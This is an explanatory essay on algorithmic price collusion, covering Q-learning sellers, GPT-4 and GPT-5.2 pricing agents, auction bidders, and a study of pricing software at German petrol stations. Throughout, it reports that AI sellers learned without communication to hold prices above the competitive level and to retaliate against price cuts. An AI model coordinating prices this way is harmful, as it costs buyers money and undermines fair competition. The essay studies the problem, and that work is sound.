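The sellers in this market used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. Each seller chose from 15 prices and kept a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. In each period, a seller did three things:

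1. It looked up the current situation in its table.
2. It charged either the price with the highest estimated value or a random price.
3. It observed its profit and updated the entry for the price it had charged.

The update rule was

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ, which sets how much the next period counts, was 0.95. Sellers chose every price at random at first, but the share of random choices fell to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

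The sellers could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, yet their average profit gain over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and how much the sellers experimented.

Prices started above the competitive level because the sellers' random early choices averaged about 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sellers that had learned to compete would have ended near 1.47. In the sessions where both sellers settled on the same constant price, that price averaged about 1.79 and ranged from about 1.62 to 1.97. These prices were all above the competitive level, but the exact price depended on each pair's history.

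To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one period. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other then cut its price to about 1.54, however large the first cut was. In most cases, the two returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

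### Could the high prices be a failure to learn?

Sellers might also charge too much because they have not discovered that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs competed by choosing how much to produce. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits had nothing to gain from cooperating, yet they restricted their output even more than the others did.

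Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether their sellers would compete when cooperation made no sense. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of this could arise because the available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Sellers without memory also earned little extra. In the main experiment, both sellers were responding optimally to each other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%. A failure to learn therefore explains little of the profit gain in this experiment.

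Slow learning is a more serious problem. At one of the middle settings, sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train their software in simulations before using it.

Training sellers in advance helps less when they face new partners, because each seller learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The sellers then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

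### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods. Each copy's prompt included prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, notes it had written in the previous period, and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The prompt did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a program.

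Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the main goal. The other encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They later tested a third version, which added that early profit is better than late profit, and repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods, with profit gains calculated from the published profits:

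| Model and instructions | Price | Profit | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, emphasis on profit | highest, sometimes above 1.92 | close to monopoly profit | close to 1 |
| GPT-4, mention of undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting and early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, emphasis on profit | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |

All four averages are above the competitive level. A preference for early profit made almost no difference here, although it should weaken cooperation because retaliation comes later. GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting instructions but earned less, so sellers can rank differently by price and by profit gain.

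GPT-4's notes help explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price was about 0.04 higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

The evidence for retaliation is weaker than with Q-learning. When a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, a GPT-4 seller with the profit instructions charged only about 0.01 less in the next period. With the undercutting instructions, it charged about 0.002 less. These are averages over ordinary price changes, and Fish and colleagues did not test whether a deliberate price cut would have been profitable.

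The choice of model also matters. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models in a market with no competitor, and only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. A model that cannot find this price alone is unlikely to reach it reliably with a rival. In a follow-up study from 2025, they found that Claude and Gemini models also tended toward high prices, though to varying degrees.

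### How much the instructions can change

Instructions had an even larger effect in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 bidders compete repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Under full competition, they would bid the item's whole value and make no profit. Bidders whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. Bidders whose instructions said instead that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

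In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices fell below the competitive level, almost to cost, when agents were explicitly told to avoid collusion. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, whereas an enforcement mechanism did. Differences in wording or in the simulated markets may explain the conflict. Either way, knowing which model a seller uses is not enough to predict the seller's prices.

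### Unlike sellers and larger markets

Real competitors often use different software, which could make coordination harder, but the evidence is mixed. When Fish and colleagues paired a GPT-4 seller given the profit instructions with one given the undercutting instructions, both charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the undercutting instructions charged less and earned more. If firms copied the instructions of their more profitable rivals, this selection could push prices down.

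*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between sellers generally weakened cooperation, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar levels of collusion whether or not the two models came from the same company.

Adding sellers makes high prices harder to maintain. In the Q-learning market, the profit gain was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of the decline comes from slower learning, since four sellers need tables with more than 750,000 entries. When Calvano and colleagues allowed more experimentation, the profit gain with three sellers rose to about 0.75. The competitive price also falls from 1.47 to 1.37 when a third seller joins, so researchers have to recalculate the baseline for each market. Fish and colleagues tested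 only pairs, so it is unclear whether their results would hold in larger markets.

Sellers can also cooperate without matching each other's prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to supply and divided the products among themselves. Researchers who looked only for similar prices could miss this.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change to the authorities immediately, so researchers and competing software can follow prices closely.

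Stations do not reveal when they start using such software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes, or breaks, in pricing behaviour. In a draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. Most such breaks occurred in mid-2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

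Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because better-managed stations might be more likely both to buy software and to raise margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of adopters within each brand to predict whether a station would adopt. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision should not depend on conditions at any one of them.

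In the 2021 draft, margins rose by about 0.8 cents per litre, or 9%, after adoption. Stations with no competitor in the same postcode area showed no statistically significant change. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but they rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, when both did. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted.

Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but they were no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the retaliation in the Q-learning market.

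The estimates changed as the study developed. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarised a later version, which used four signs of adoption instead of three. The four included responses to oil prices and local weather. The marketing research organisation MSI (2024) published another figure when it announced a talk by Ershov.

| Source | Stations classified as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
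|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft by Assad | not stated | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | about 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Clark and Ershov | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40% |
| MSI | not stated | not stated | 30% |

The last column covers areas with two stations for the two drafts, and areas with two or three stations for the later sources. In every version, margins rise only where stations have local competitors or, in the later summary, rise much more there than elsewhere. The size of the increase is less certain.

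### Could something else have raised the margins?

Higher demand or lower costs can raise margins without a change in competition. The software may also predict demand better, which would help even a station with no rivals. The best evidence against these explanations is the comparison between stations with and without competitors, because such changes should affect both groups. The comparison is imperfect because a station alone in its postcode area may have a rival just across the boundary.

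A change in a brand's pricing policy is harder to rule out. Suppose a head office told its stations to follow rivals more closely, without buying new software. Many of the stations would show sudden changes in behaviour and count as adopters, and any rise in margins would look like an effect of the software in the brand-level comparison. Stations without rivals would be largely unaffected, as they are in the data. Shell introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, too early to explain the changes in 2017, but a similar policy at another brand could have caused them.

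The faster response to price cuts is also weaker evidence than it appears. Stations were classified as adopters partly by how quickly they responded to rivals, so adopters were bound to respond faster on average. But the method did not require them to match cuts more often while responding to increases as before.

The year-long delay suggests that the software learned to avoid competition, but it cannot have learned in the same way as the simulated sellers. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make about 7,300 changes in a year, less than 1% of the 850,000 periods that Q-learning needed. The real software would have to learn much faster or start with knowledge from earlier data.

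It is also unknown which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If competing stations used the same program, its design could have raised their prices together, just as a shared base model can give language models the same errors. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities survey which software stations use, which would help distinguish this explanation from independent learning.

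### How predictable is the rise, and where does it stop?

In simulations, researchers can predict that prices will end above the competitive level if there are few sellers and those sellers can observe one another's prices and value future profit. When the sellers are language models, the prediction also depends on their instructions. The exact price is much harder to predict, and it differed even between identical pairs of Q-learning sellers.

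Earlier work had not firmly predicted the German result. Legal scholars had warned before 2017 that algorithms might raise prices, but economists disagreed. The 2021 draft cites work by Miklós-Thal and Tucker showing that better demand predictions can make undercutting more tempting in some markets. Calvano and colleagues published their results after the German stations had adopted the software, so the similarity between the two studies supports an explanation of the German result but doesn't show that anyone successfully predicted it.

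The direction may also differ in other markets. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This alone does not show that the software caused the growth. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) argues that pricing algorithms can benefit buyers where searching for products takes much effort, and reports data from online shops that fit this prediction. However, it identifies sellers that use algorithms by how closely their prices follow competitors' prices, and shared costs could produce the same pattern.

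The monopoly price sets a rough ceiling, because charging more reduces the sellers' combined profit. Most Q-learning sellers settled somewhat below it, but partly because the program gradually phased out their experiments with other prices. Real markets also keep changing. When a competitor entered and left the simulated market at random, the profit gain fell below 0.60.

The German data in the 2021 draft end in December 2018. Most adopting stations began using the algorithms in mid-2017, and margins took about a year to start rising, so the data cover only about six months of higher margins at a typical pair of adopting stations. That is too short to show whether margins had levelled off.
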